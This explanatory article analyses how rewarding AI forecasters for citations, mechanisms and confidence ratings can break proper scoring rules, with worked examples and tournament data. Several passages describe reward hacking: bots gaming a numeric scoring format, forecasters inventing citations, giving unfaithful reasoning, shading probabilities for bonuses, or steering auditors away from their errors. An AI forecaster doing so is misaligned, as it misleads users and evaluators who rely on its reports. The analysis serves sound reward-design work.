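# Rewarding AI forecasters for citations, mechanisms and confidence: when it breaks honest probability reporting

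## What an AI forecaster submits and how its probability is scored

An AI forecaster is a program, usually built around a large language model, that answers questions about future events with probabilities. Startups sell these forecasts, researchers run tournaments that compare them with human forecasts, and developers train models to improve them. The people who commission forecasts increasingly also ask the program for its sources, an explanation of how the event would come about and a rating of its own confidence. Some of them grade these additions or train models on the grades. Whether the program still reports its probability honestly when the additions are rewarded depends on how the reward is designed.

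An AI forecaster submits a probability that an event will happen. In 2024, for example, Metaculus, a website where people and programs forecast public events for points and prizes, asked whether China's youth unemployment rate for August would be above 18.0%. According to Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI*, the bots (accounts that AI programs operate) put the chance at 62%, while the site's hand-picked professional forecasters, the Pros, put it at 6%. The rate was above 18%.

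A forecast record is everything the forecaster submits on a question. A full record here might have looked like this, though only the first entry is real:

- Probability: 62%.
- Citations: the national statistics bureau's release for July, which reported a steep rise.
- Mechanism: graduates enter the job market in summer faster than employers hire them, so the July rise carries over into August.
- Confidence: moderate.

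A reader can check the citation immediately by opening it, but has to wait for the August figure to check the probability. The mechanism is harder to check, because a rate above 18% would fit many explanations of why it rose. A user who sees only the word "moderate" can't tell whether it describes how much evidence the program found or how far the program expects the 62% to move after another day of reading.

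### Scoring the probability

Suppose a forecaster's information supports a probability of 0.7, which we call its belief, q. Thef​orecaster then submits a probability, called its report, p. The two can differ, and the user sees only p. A scoring rule calculates a score from the report and the outcome. The rule is proper if the forecaster's expected score is highest when p equals q, and strictly proper if no other report does as well.

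The simplest such rule, the Brier reward, is minus the squared gap between p and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. On the unemployment question, the bots forecast 62% and received −(1 − 0.62)², or −0.144, while the Pros forecast 6% and received −0.884.

Before the outcome arrives, the forecaster can only work with expectations. With probability q the event happens and the reward is −(1 − p)². With probability 1 − q it does not, and the reward is −p². Weight the two, expand the squares, and the result is

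expected Brier reward = −q(1 − q) − (p − q)²

The first term is the uncertainty in the event itself, which no report can reduce. The second is the penalty for misreporting, which equals the square of the gap between report and belief. With q = 0.7, an honest report of 0.7 has an expected reward of −0.21. A report of 0.9 has an expected reward of −(0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81) = −0.25, which is lower by 0.04, the square of 0.2.

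The other common rule is the log score, the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It too is strictly proper, but it treats errors differently. As the forum reference entry *Scoring Rules* notes, it punishes overconfidence harder than underconfidence. For a forecaster whose belief is 0.7, the two rules compare like this (natural logarithms, higher is better):

| Report p | Expected Brier reward | Loss against honesty | Expected log score | Loss against honesty |
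|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.2500 | 0.0400 | −0.693 | 0.082 |
| 0.70 | −0.2100 | 0 | −0.611 | 0 |
| 0.75 | −0.2125 | 0.0025 | −0.617 | 0.006 |
| 0.90 | −0.2500 | 0.0400 | −0.765 | 0.154 |
| 0.99 | −0.2941 | 0.0841 | −1.389 | 0.778 |

Under the Brier reward, 0.5 and 0.9 are equally bad reports, since both miss by 0.2. Under the log score the bolder miss costs nearly twice as much, and a forecaster that reports certainty and turns out wrong loses without limit. What the rules share is that both are nearly flat close to the honest report. Shading 0.70 up to 0.75 costs almost nothing under either. (Many authors flip the signs and treat both scores as penalties, so that lower is better. The substance does not change.)

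A forecaster is calibrated if the events it gives 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Calibration is measured over many forecasts, and on its own it is a weak property. In the bot tournament that Metaculus ran in the spring of 2026, 33% of the yes-or-no questions resolved Yes. A program that answered 33% every time would have been perfectly calibrated on that set without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. Its average Brier reward would have been about −0.22, against −0.25 for a program that always answered 50%. Proper scoring rules reward both calibration and sharpness, which for yes-or-no questions means giving probabilities close to 0 or 1. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) adopts the usual aim from the statistical literature, which is to make forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping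 them calibrated.

### Why users want reasons as well

An explanation doesn't affect a forecast's score, but most people who read forecasts find one useful. An official who hears 6% from one source and 62% from another can only compare their track records. If the official also learns that the low number rests on the usual seasonal decline and the high one on the jump in July, they can debate the reasoning. Reasons also help the official decide what to do. With only a probability of high unemployment, a ministry can't tell whether to subsidise hiring or wait for the summer to pass, or which news should change the forecast.

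Outcomes arrive late, and each one carries little information. Metaculus (2026) stopped asking questions for its spring tournament in April and allowed until the end of May for the last of them to resolve, even though the tournament was designed for quick answers. Some of the most useful questions never resolve. A conditional question, such as what would happen to the stock market if one party won an election, has no outcome to score if that party loses. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) counts answering such questions among the main abilities that AI forecasters still have to demonstrate.

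Noise in the scores kept Metaculus from separating its ten best bots, even after 297 scored questions in the spring tournament. Their average scores ran from 13.2 to 18.9 points, with confidence intervals about 8.5 points wide. The noise is greater on a single question. In early 2025 Metaculus asked whether any of its own bots would finish in the top 100 of a quarterly competition. The Pros had looked up the bots' standing, 277th and 299th, and gave a probability of 0.7%. The bots had failed to find their current rank, were optimistic about AI progress in general, and gave 81%. Metaculus records that the event happened, though a careful reader of the two rationales would surely have preferred the Pros'. Anyone who pays for rationales has to accept that a single outcome is a poor test of reasoning and that a good-looking rationale is a poor guide to the outcome.

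Forecasting has produced few written reasons despite their value, and the standard explanation is incentives. Distinguishing skill from luck takes many questions, and tournaments reward accuracy across all of them. A forecaster with a spare hour therefore does better to make a rough estimate on one more question than to write up the sources and model behind the last one. As a result, much of what good forecasters know about a subject goes unwritten. In the spring tournament, for example, Metaculus opened a new question every two hours, closed it after ninety minutes, and ranked bots by the sum of their scores, so a bot could improve its rank by answering more questions.

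The argument is weaker for programs than for people, because a language model can write three paragraphs of reasoning quickly and for a fraction of a cent. But a prize for accuracy still gives a bot maker no incentive to ensure that the written reasons are correct, complete, or the ones that actually influenced the probability.

### What Metaculus requires and what it pays for

Metaculus requires every bot in its spring 2026 *AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* to post a comment explaining its reasoning with each forecast. Under the rules of the first season, in 2024, a prediction counted only if it came with a rationale, which stayed hidden from competitors until the question closed. Metaculus also said that it would not score the text.

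The written reasoning is an entry condition and doesn't affect the size of the prize. The final ranking in spring 2026 came from the forecasts alone, so two bots that gave the same probability would have earned the same, whatever the quality of their reasoning. For later seasons, Metaculus's general competition rules also allocate prizes by forecast accuracy, unless a competition's own page provides for other criteria and a panel of judges. Requiring reasons without scoring them is about the safest way to ask for them, but nobody gains anything by making them good.

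Metaculus enters its own bots to compare language models, and their prompt draws out somewhat better explanations than two dull sentences. For a yes-or-no question, the model must write down the time left, the outcome if nothing changes, a scenario that ends in No and a scenario that ends in Yes before giving its probability. That amounts to a rudimentary mechanism field, and again no one grades it.

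Metaculus has sometimes rewarded human forecasters for their comments as well as their forecasts. One edition of the Metaculus Cup, its seasonal competition, split $5,000 between a forecasting prize and a prize for the ten best comments. Metaculus said explicitly that a comment could win for its reasoning even if it pointed in the wrong direction. The commenting prize was therefore outcome-blind, meaning that judges awarded it without regard to how the question resolved.

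Outside tournaments, AI forecasters now often supply a rationale with the forecast as part of the product. *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), from Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, presents AI probabilities alongside those of experts and the Metaculus community. It includes the reasoning that three forecasting startups (Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch) gave for their probabilities. Some developers also train forecasters on graded reasoning.

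### How good the probabilities are

All this matters more now that the programs no longer forecast badly. Each season Metaculus uses log scores to compare a team of its ten best bots with a team of ten Pros on about a hundred shared questions. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. If an event happens, the bot team's score is 100 times the natural logarithm of its probability divided by the Pros' probability. A score of zero is a draw, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

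In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team scored −20.03. On a yes-or-no question, that score means the bots gave the actual outcome about 82% as much probability as the Pros did. In spring 2026, the score was −1.25 over 99 questions, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so Metaculus could not confidently say that the Pros were ahead. Individually, nine of the ten Pros still beat every bot.

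The gap between bots and Pros narrowed again in the summer season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December, reports a score of −0.26 for a team of the ten best bots, which is far from statistically significant. Only four of the ten Pros now beat every bot. A team of all 274 entrants did much worse, scoring −12.08. The Forecasting Research Institute also judges that the top models have probably matched superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on its own benchmark (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). Alexander goes a little further and writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat top human performance on traditional questions.

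These margins help show how much damage a reward might do. If something induces the forecaster whose belief is 0.7 to report 0.75, it loses 0.64 points in expectation on the head-to-head scale, more than twice the summer gap between bots and Pros. If it reports 0.9, it loses about 15 points, which is most of the amount by which bots have narrowed the gap since 2025. The smaller loss would be undetectable in practice, because a season of a hundred questions leaves an uncertainty of more than three points either way.

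### What can go wrong when the extras pay

Reward hacking means scoring well on the measured reward while doing worse on what it was meant to measure. It can happen even when forecasters submit no rationale. On some numeric questions whose answers could only be whole numbers, such as a month's aircraft deliveries, Metaculus at first accepted a smooth probability curve over the whole range. Some bot makers noticed that they could raise their scores, without any better idea of the answer, by putting all their probability in spikes on the whole numbers. Metaculus calls the result a "porcupine distribution" and converts such questions to a format where the spikes give no advantage.

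That was a flaw in a carefully built accuracy score, which compares a forecast with a definite outcome. Citations, mechanisms and confidence ratings usually can't be scored against anything as definite, and a bonus for them (any reward added to the scoring rule) risks messier problems.

The crudest form is invented support. If each citation is rewarded, a program that found one relevant source can gain by citing four, and the other three may be irrelevant, may not contain what the program attributes to them, or may not exist. Reasoning can be abused in the same way. Xu and colleagues point out that a coherent trace of an agent's steps may not be faithful, since agents can reach conclusions that their earlier steps do not support. They add that this is especially hard to catch in forecasting because nobody yet knows the right answer.

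A bonus can also produce needless elaboration. Suppose a forecaster's actual reason for reporting 62% is that the July figure jumped and such jumps tend to persist. A judge who likes detail may give a larger bonus for six linked causes and a page of background. The forecaster still reports 62%, but the reader has to search for the reason that mattered and may trust the forecast more than it deserves.

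A scoring rule is meant to stop a forecaster from reporting a probability other than the one it believes. A judge may find a confident story more convincing than a hesitant one, or a program may collect support more easily for a bold claim than for a middling one. Either way, the bonus is larger at 0.75 than at the honest 0.70. Moving to 0.75 lowers the expected Brier reward by only 0.0025, so the shift is worthwhile if it raises the bonus by more than that.

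## How to test whether a bonus leaves honest reporting optimal

Whether a forecaster gains by reporting 0.75 instead of 0.70 depends on how fast the bonus rises between the two reports and how fast the expected score falls. A designer can work out both before paying or training anyone. The total reward is

total reward = S(p, y) + λB

where S is the proper scoring rule, y is the outcome (1 or 0), B is the bonus and λ is its weight. B can depend on anything in the forecast record, and sometimes on the outcome too. The test has four steps:

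1. Write down everything that affects B, including whatever sways the judge without appearing in the rubric (the judge's list of criteria).
2. For each possible report p, find the largest bonus the forecaster could expect by pairing that p with the citations, mechanism and confidence rating that suit it best. Subtract the cost of producing them. The result is the effective bonus, b(p).
3. If b(p) is the same for every p, the honest report is still the best one and the test is over.
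4. If b(p) varies, take a range of beliefs and find, for each q, the report that maximises the expected score plus λb(p). The gap between that report and q is the distortion.

Step 2 is easy to get wrong because a judge who never sees the probability can still create a bonus that depends on it. Suppose the judge gives higher grades to decisive rationales. A decisive rationale looks odd next to a forecast of 50%, so a forecaster that has to keep its record consistent can get the full bonus only by moving p away from 50%. Differences in effort can also favor some probabilities over others. If a forecast of 95% takes two searches to support but a forecast of 60% takes ten, a flat bonus for "well-supported" records is worth more, net of effort, at 95%. One way to estimate b(p) is to have a model write the best record it can for each of ten probabilities on the same question, then plot the judge's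 grades against p.

A bonus can distort reports without anyone intending it, because training makes high-reward outputs more frequent whether or not the model reasons about the judge. For the same reason, step 1 should cover terms that the training software adds. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) left out the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model because it trades forecast quality for closeness to that model. Some ways of rescaling rewards during training also change which report scores best.

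The test assumes that the forecaster maximises its expected reward, which is true of most training but not of every person or company competing for money. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) explains that a rule that is proper for a risk-neutral forecaster can fail for a risk-averse one. Suppose a forecaster receives 1 − (p − y)² in cash, and its satisfaction grows with the square root of the cash. If its belief is 0.70, its best report is about 0.65, even with no bonus. A designer who knows how the forecaster values money can restore honesty by choosing payments whose value to the forecaster follows a proper rule.

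The test also takes the forecaster's information as given. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to search for news and then report a probability. They split its shortfall into an information gap, where the model misses available evidence, and a reporting gap, where its probability doesn't match the evidence it found. The four steps test only for a reporting gap. A citation bonus can pass them and still lead a forecaster to search for pages that are easy to cite instead of pages that would change its forecast, which would make its reports less accurate even though they were honest.

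### The size of the distortion

Let G(q) be the expected score of an honest forecaster with belief q. For the Brier reward it is −q(1 − q), so an honest forecaster expects −0.25 at a belief of 0.5 and −0.09 at a belief of 0.9. Plotted against q, G is a U-shaped curve. The statistician Leonard Savage showed in 1971 that this curve determines the whole scoring rule, and Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give a rigorous version. For a yes-or-no question,

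reward if the event happens = G(p) + (1 − p)G′(p)

reward if it doesn't happen = G(p) − pG′(p)

where G′ is the slope of the curve. Weighting the first line by q and the second by 1 − q gives

expected score = G(p) + (q − p)G′(p)

This is the height, at q, of the tangent to the curve at p. A tangent to a U-shaped curve lies below the curve everywhere except where they touch, so the forecaster gets the highest expected score from the tangent at q, which means reporting honestly.

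Now add the bonus. As p changes, the expected score changes at the rate (q − p)G″(p), where G″ is the curvature of G, and the bonus changes at the rate λb′(p). At the best report the two rates cancel, so

p − q = λb′(p) / G″(p)

The distortion is the weighted slope of the bonus divided by G″, the curvature of the scoring rule. G″ is 2 everywhere for the Brier reward and 1/(p(1 − p)) for the log score, which is 4 at a report of 0.5, about 11 at 0.9 and about 101 at 0.99. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) interprets G″ as the weight a scoring rule gives to each part of the probability scale. The formula applies where b is smooth and the best report lies strictly between 0 and 1. Where b has jumps or corners, the designer has to compare total rewards directly.

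Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) derive a more general form of this relation in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*. In their setting, an AI agent reports its chance of success, and the report both earns an accuracy score and determines whether the agent gets permission to act. Only the ratio of λ to the weight on accuracy matters, so doubling that weight has the same effect as halving λ. The scale of the score therefore matters when a designer borrows a λ from other work. For instance, Gneiting and Raftery define the Brier score as the sum of the squared errors on Yes and on No, which doubles every value. This raises the curvature to 4, so the same λ produces half the distortion.

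Reducing the bonus weight λ shrinks the distortion but doesn't remove it unless λ is zero. Under the Brier reward, shifting the report by d from the honest probability lowers the expected reward by d², while the weighted bonus rises by about λb′d, where b′ is the bonus's slope at the honest report. If that slope isn't zero, a small enough shift in the right direction always raises the total. For example, with a slope of 1 and a λ of 0.01, a shift of 0.001 adds 0.00001 through the bonus and loses 0.000001 of Brier reward. Cutting λ to a tenth cuts the distortion to about a tenth. If a designer can tolerate a distortion of 0.01 under the Brier reward and the bonus's slope never exceeds 1, λ can be as high as 0.02.

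Any outcome-blind bonus whose effective value b varies with p breaks strict properness, whether or not it is smooth. Subtracting the second of Savage's equations from the first gives G′(p) as the difference between the reward for Yes and the reward for No. An outcome-blind bonus adds the same amount to both rewards, so the difference stays the same. If the new total were also proper, that difference would have to be the slope of G + λb, the new expected reward under honest reporting. G and G + λb would then have the same slope everywhere and differ only by a constant, so b would have to be constant.

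*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion. Both papers explain that a bonus that is a straight line in p can also distort reports, although their summaries refer to "non-affine" bonuses, meaning those that are not a straight line. For example, the bonus b(p) = p with λ = 0.1 raises reports by 0.05 under the Brier reward, up to a maximum report of 1.

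A bonus that breaks strict properness can still leave honest reporting optimal for some beliefs, so a designer who tests only one belief could easily miss the problem. With the smooth bonus (2p − 1)² and a λ of 0.1, a forecaster whose belief is 0.70 does best by reporting 0.83. A forecaster whose belief is 0.50 does best by reporting it honestly until λ reaches 0.25, because the bonus is flat at its minimum, p = 0.50.

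The test should also cover the scoring rule as implemented in code. Developers often put a floor under the log score so that a single confident miss can't incur an unlimited penalty, and Ye and colleagues note that the floored version is no longer exactly proper. If the score never uses a probability below 0.001 for the outcome that happened, a forecaster with a belief of 0.002 expects −0.0138 from reporting zero, which is better than the −0.0144 expected from an honest report. The effect is tiny on most questions, but it matters for rare disasters, where the user needs to distinguish a probability of 0.002 from zero.

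### A worked example: paying for decisiveness

Suppose the judge prefers decisive forecasts, so that B = |2p − 1|, and λ is 0.1. The bonus is 0 for a forecast of 50% and 1 for a forecast of 0% or 100%. Its slope is 2 above 50% and −2 below it.

Under the Brier reward, the distortion is 0.1 × 2 / 2 = 0.1, so a forecaster who believes 0.70 reports 0.80. An honest report would earn −0.21 from the score and 0.04 from the bonus, for a total of −0.17. Reporting 0.80 earns −0.22 and 0.06, for a total of −0.16. Reporting 0.90 doubles the distortion but earns −0.17, the same as an honest report. Under the log score, the formula is p − 0.70 = 0.2p(1 − p), so the forecaster reports about 0.74.

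At a belief of 0.50, the Brier forecaster does equally well by reporting 0.40 or 0.60, and better than by honestly reporting 0.50. Two copies of the same model with the same evidence could therefore disagree by 20 percentage points, and a reader would find no fact that explains the gap.

The table gives the best report for several beliefs and weights. Beliefs below 0.50 are mirror images.

| Belief q | Brier, λ = 0.02 | Brier, λ = 0.1 | Brier, λ = 0.3 | Log, λ = 0.02 | Log, λ = 0.1 | Log, λ = 0.3 |
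|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.52 or 0.48 | 0.60 or 0.40 | 0.80 or 0.20 | 0.51 or 0.49 | 0.55 or 0.45 | 0.64 or 0.36 |
| 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

The bonus distorts reports less under the log score than under the Brier score, though part of this advantage is only a matter of scale. At 0.5 the log score curves twice as sharply as the Brier reward, so halving it would remove the difference there. Near 0 and 1, the log score would keep its advantage even if halved. With a λ of 0.3, the Brier forecaster claims certainty at a belief of 0.70, whereas the log forecaster never does, because the log score's penalty for a wrong forecast grows without limit as the forecast approaches certainty.

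These errors are large by the standards of current forecasting. Reporting 0.80 instead of an honest 0.70 loses about 2.8 points in expectation on the scale Metaculus uses to compare its bot and Pro teams. The gap between those teams in summer 2026 was about a tenth of that.

Lovén and Tarkoma point out that a user who knows the bonus exactly can correct for the distortion by subtracting λb′(p)/G″(p) from the report. This recovers the belief for the reports of 0.70 and 0.80 in the third column. It fails when different beliefs lead to the same report, as when beliefs of 0.90 and 0.95 both lead to 1.00. The same problem arises if the judge prefers caution and the sign of the bonus is reversed, so that hedged forecasts earn more. Every belief between 0.40 and 0.60 then leads to a report of exactly 0.50.

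### Which bonuses pass

A bonus that depends only on the evidence passes the test. Suppose the designer pays a fixed amount for every cited page that exists and contains the figure attributed to it. If the forecaster could attach the same pages to any probability p, the bonus b(p) is constant, so honest reporting remains optimal.

Format checks usually leave honest reporting optimal for the same reason. Ye and colleagues trained their model on the Brier reward plus a format term that is zero for valid output and negative otherwise. They prove that the format term leaves the best forecasts unchanged, assuming that some way of forecasting both maximises accuracy and satisfies every check. In the version of their system that keeps notes between forecasts, one check requires the notes to agree with the reported probability. This is harmless because a model can write matching notes for any probability.

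Requiring the evidence to justify the probability is much riskier. If a judge is asked "Do these sources support a forecast of 62%?", the answer depends on how easily the forecaster can make a case for each number. If the best available case for 62% earns a grade of 0.6 and the best case for 82% earns 0.8, the slope of the grade against the reported probability is 1, and a λ of 0.1 raises a Brier-scored forecaster's optimal report by 0.05. A careful judge who penalises overstatement could produce a slope in the other direction, and honest reporting would remain optimal only if the two tendencies happened to cancel.

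A bonus that is itself a proper scoring rule does no harm. Gneiting and Raftery note that sums of proper rules are proper, since the honest report maximises every part at once. A designer can add a log score to the Brier reward, or score the forecaster properly on a second question. Terms that depend only on the outcome are harmless too, as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, point out. Subtracting a rival's score from the forecaster's, for example, changes nothing as long as the forecaster can't influence the rival. (A reward that also pays for choosing the right answer needs a bounded calibration score such as Brier, as *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) shows.)

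A rule that looks proper can fail on a detail such as how it handles ties. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026) examines a proper rule with an added penalty, of size λ, for forecasts whose most probable outcome fails to occur. If several outcomes tie for most probable and any of them counts as correct, a forecaster that gives every outcome the same probability never pays the penalty. In the paper's worked case, this uniform forecast has a higher expected score than the honest one once λ exceeds about 0.093, and the penalty as originally published was already above that level. On a yes-or-no question with the Brier reward, a forecaster with a belief of 0.60 would report exactly 0.50 once λ passed 0.025. Specifying which outcome counts in a tie fixes the problem.

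Whether honest reporting is optimal can also depend on how the items to check are chosen. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) scores a model's statements about which factors influenced its answer. An auditor changes a factor, sees how often the answer changes, and applies a squared-error score like the Brier score. The score is strictly proper if the auditor fixes the chance of testing each factor in advance. If that chance depends on the model's statements, honest reporting may no longer be optimal, because the model might score better with statements that steer the auditor away from its errors.

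### Pass-or-fail gates and multipliers

A pass-or-fail gate is harmless only if passing does not depend on the reported probability p. Requiring that cited links open is fine, but requiring a forecast of at least 80% for the front page distorts reports if the forecaster gains from appearing there. Under the Brier reward, raising a report from the true belief q to a threshold t lowers the expected reward by (t − q)², so the forecaster gains from doing so whenever t − q is smaller than the square root of the gate's value. If passing is worth λ = 0.01, a forecaster whose belief is between 0.70 and 0.80 gains by reporting 0.80. If the same 0.01 is instead spread evenly over the whole scale, as b(p) = p, the distortion is only 0.005.

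A bonus that ranges from 0 to 1 can never move a Brier report by more than √λ, because the forecaster can gain at most λ from the bonus by misreporting. A designer can use this bound without knowing anything else about the judge, but it requires a very small λ. Guaranteeing a distortion of at most 0.01, for example, requires a λ of no more than 0.0001.

If the designer only needs a yes-or-no decision, an approval threshold can still work. Lovén and Tarkoma show that the approver can raise it to allow for exaggeration. Suppose approval is worth 0.04 to a Brier forecaster and the approver wants to accept only beliefs of at least 0.60. A threshold of 0.80 does this, because a forecaster with a belief of 0.60 would lose exactly 0.04 in expected score by reporting 0.80, and one with a lower belief would lose more. But everyone with a belief between 0.60 and 0.80 reports 0.80, so readers can't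 learn those forecasters' actual probabilities.

When a gate rejects a whole record, the penalty must be harsh enough that a forecaster never gains by being rejected. If a rejected record earned −0.20 under the Brier reward, a forecaster with a belief between 0.28 and 0.72 would do better by submitting invalid output, because its honest forecast has an expected reward below −0.20. Turtel and colleagues avoid this by giving invalid output −1 under the Brier reward and −8 under a log score whose worst valid value is about −6.9.

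Multiplying the score by a quality grade causes a similar problem. The Brier reward is never positive, so a low grade shrinks the loss. A forecaster with a belief of 0.70 expects −0.21 with a grade of 1 and −0.042 with a grade of 0.2, and therefore gains by writing badly. Adding 1 to the score before multiplying fixes this by changing the expected rewards to 0.79 and 0.158. The log score has no lower limit, so a designer has to impose one before using the same fix. The grade must still not depend on p, or the multiplier will distort the report.

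Multipliers that depend on the outcome are worse. If errors count w₁ times when the event happens and w₀ times when it doesn't, the best Brier report is

p = qw₁ / (qw₁ + (1 − q)w₀)

Skill scores, which meteorologists use to compare a forecast with a simple reference, divide the forecaster's improvement over the reference by the improvement a perfect forecast would have made. Gneiting and Raftery warn that such scores are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper. Suppose the reference forecast for a single question is 33%. The reference does badly if the event happens and well if it doesn't, so dividing by its squared error makes the same squared error by the forecaster count about four times as much when the answer is No. A forecaster who believes the probability is 70% then maximizes their expected score by reporting 36%. The incentive to misreport fades if the designer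 averages scores over many questions before dividing, which is a good reason never to compute skill scores question by question.

### Contests, platforms and reputations

Forecasting contests showed that prizes can undermine proper scoring rules long before anyone graded a language model's citations. A forecaster who wants to finish first isn't trying to maximise their expected score. A contestant who expects to lose gains from exaggerating, because a bold forecast may lift them past better forecasters if it comes true, and they had little chance of the prize anyway if it fails.

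*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that hedging can beat honesty in the long run for the best contestant, contrary to a common defence of honest reporting. In its example, one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, while everyone else knows nothing and reports close to 50%. Suppose the likelier outcome of each event has a probability of 0.9. If the expert reports 0.9 each time, she beats a rival who always says 50% only when more than 70% of the likelier outcomes occur. If she reports 0.7, she needs only more than 60%. Her average score falls, but she is less likely to lose her lead, and with 32 or more events this hedging beats staying within 0.04 of her beliefs.

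The example is extreme, since real rivals know something. Monroe and colleagues also find that two contestants report almost honestly when both have a real chance of winning and neither is sure what the other will report. Still, the example shows that adding questions is not always enough.

Short contests can reward dishonest reports. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a perfect forecaster competing against 30 others over five numeric questions. The perfect forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when it reported honestly, 16.2% when it distorted one answer, and 17.3% when it distorted two. With 5,000 simulated contests, the first increase is too large to be noise, but the second could be noise. With about ten questions, distorting a single answer helped much less.

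They also found a flaw in the scoring of Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, and its sister platforms. The sites multiplied a forecaster's time-averaged Brier score by the share of the question's life during which the forecaster had taken part. For example, an event might have a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, on a question that otherwise resolves No after a year. The first two weeks count in full if the event happens, but for only 2/52 of the score if it doesn't. The multiplier therefore depends on the outcome, and the formula above gives a best opening report of 74% for a belief of 10%.

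Sempere and Lawsen point to a question on whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office, where the crowd's forecasts started suspiciously high. They don't think anyone deliberately did the calculation. One question is weak evidence that the incentive changed forecasts, but the algebra proves that the incentive exists.

Mechanisms that economists design for honesty can still depend on fragile assumptions. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) describes a competition in which honest reporting is optimal for forecasters who would not change their minds on seeing each other's reports. If they would, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.80 does best by reporting 0.843. Any slight exaggeration helps her, so she can benefit without calculating this figure.

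Concern for reputation can instead pull forecasts toward the consensus. In *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) model forecasters who want clients to think they are well informed. If clients take forecasts at face value, the forecasters shade them toward what everyone already expected. If clients allow for this, the forecasts are no longer biased but become vaguer. In a winner-takes-all contest, by contrast, forecasters exaggerate their differences from one another. The direction of the distortion depends on which reports earn the extra reward, so a designer can't infer it just from knowing that forecasters have something to gain.

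If the designer knows what the forecaster gains from a decision, deducting that gain from the payment can make honest reporting optimal again. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, describes a mayor who will move a ceremony from the park to a banquet hall if rain looks likely, and a weather forecaster related to the hall's owner. If the mayor pays the forecaster by a proper scoring rule and deducts whatever the forecaster gains from the decision, the net reward is proper again. Boutilier proves that every proper payment in this setting has that form. For a judge's bonus, the designer would deduct an estimate of b(p) from each grade, so that a record earns only the amount by which its grade exceeds what its probability would have earned anyway.

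The estimate of the forecaster's gain has to be accurate. If its errors span a range δ, in the same units as the reward, a forecaster scored with the Brier rule can still profit from misreporting a probability by up to √δ. For example, a range of 0.01 leaves room for a misreport of up to 0.1.

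## How to reward citations without paying for invented or one-sided ones

Before rewarding citations, a designer should work out how much a forecaster already gains by finding evidence. Suppose it assigns an event a probability of 0.5, and some research will move that probability to 0.9 or 0.1 with equal chances. The research raises the expected Brier reward from −0.25 to −0.09, so it is worth doing without a bonus if the effort it takes, measured in the same units, is less than 0.16.

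Under the Brier reward, the value of research is the variance of the belief it will produce. Here the belief ends up 0.4 away from its starting point either way, so the research is worth 0.4², or 0.16. A search that will move a belief of 0.70 up or down by two percentage points is worth only 0.0004. A bonus of 0.05 for a single citation is therefore large, because it equals the value of research that moves the belief up or down by about 22 percentage points.

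Repeating the same evidence doesn't improve a forecast. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of a coin whose chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1. Before any flips, the probability that tomorrow's flip lands heads is 1/2. One observed head raises it to 2/3. A second report of the same flip leaves it at 2/3, whereas a head on a separate flip raises it to 3/4. Seeing the first flip improves the expected Brier score by 0.028, and seeing a separate second flip improves it by another 0.014. Ten newspapers that reprint one agency story likewise add no more evidence than the original story, but a bonus per citation rewards all ten.

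### Paying for more research through the score

A designer who wants more research can get it by changing the score. Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2020), in *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, calculated how much research different proper rules encourage. Noarov (2020), in *Will it Rain Tomorrow?*, explains the model with a weather forecaster who can simulate tomorrow as often as she likes, at a fixed cost per run. If it rains in h of n runs, her belief is (h + 1)/(n + 2). Under the Brier reward, one more run raises her expected reward by

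q(1 − q)/(n + 3)²

When her belief is near 0.5, the eleventh run is worth about 0.0015 and the fifty-first less than 0.0001. She stops when the gain from another run falls below its cost.

Larger payments lead the forecaster to do more runs, but with steeply diminishing returns. When runs are cheap, a designer has to multiply the payments by four to double the number of runs, and by sixteen to halve the forecaster's average error. The choice between the common scoring rules matters less. Neyman and colleagues put the rules on a common scale, where a forecaster who does no research earns 0 and one who knows the true probabilities earns 1 on average. The average error is then about 3% above the lowest achievable under the log score and about 10% above it under the Brier reward. Raising the Brier payments by half would close the 10% gap.

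The choice of rule matters more when the forecaster has a single piece of research to do or skip. In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020) looked for the proper rule, with scores between 0 and 1, that most rewards doing the research. For a starting belief of 0.5, the best rule gives a score of 1 if the forecast is on the correct side of 0.5 and 0 if it is on the wrong side. Research that moves the belief by 5 percentage points is then worth 0.05, twenty times its value under the Brier reward.

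A serious drawback of this rule is that reports of 0.51 and 0.99 earn the same reward. Li and colleagues note that mixing in a little of a strictly proper rule restores the incentive to report the exact probability. The designer also needs to know the starting belief. Li and colleagues prove that when the designer doesn't know it, the Brier reward's incentive is within a constant factor of the best that any rule can guarantee.

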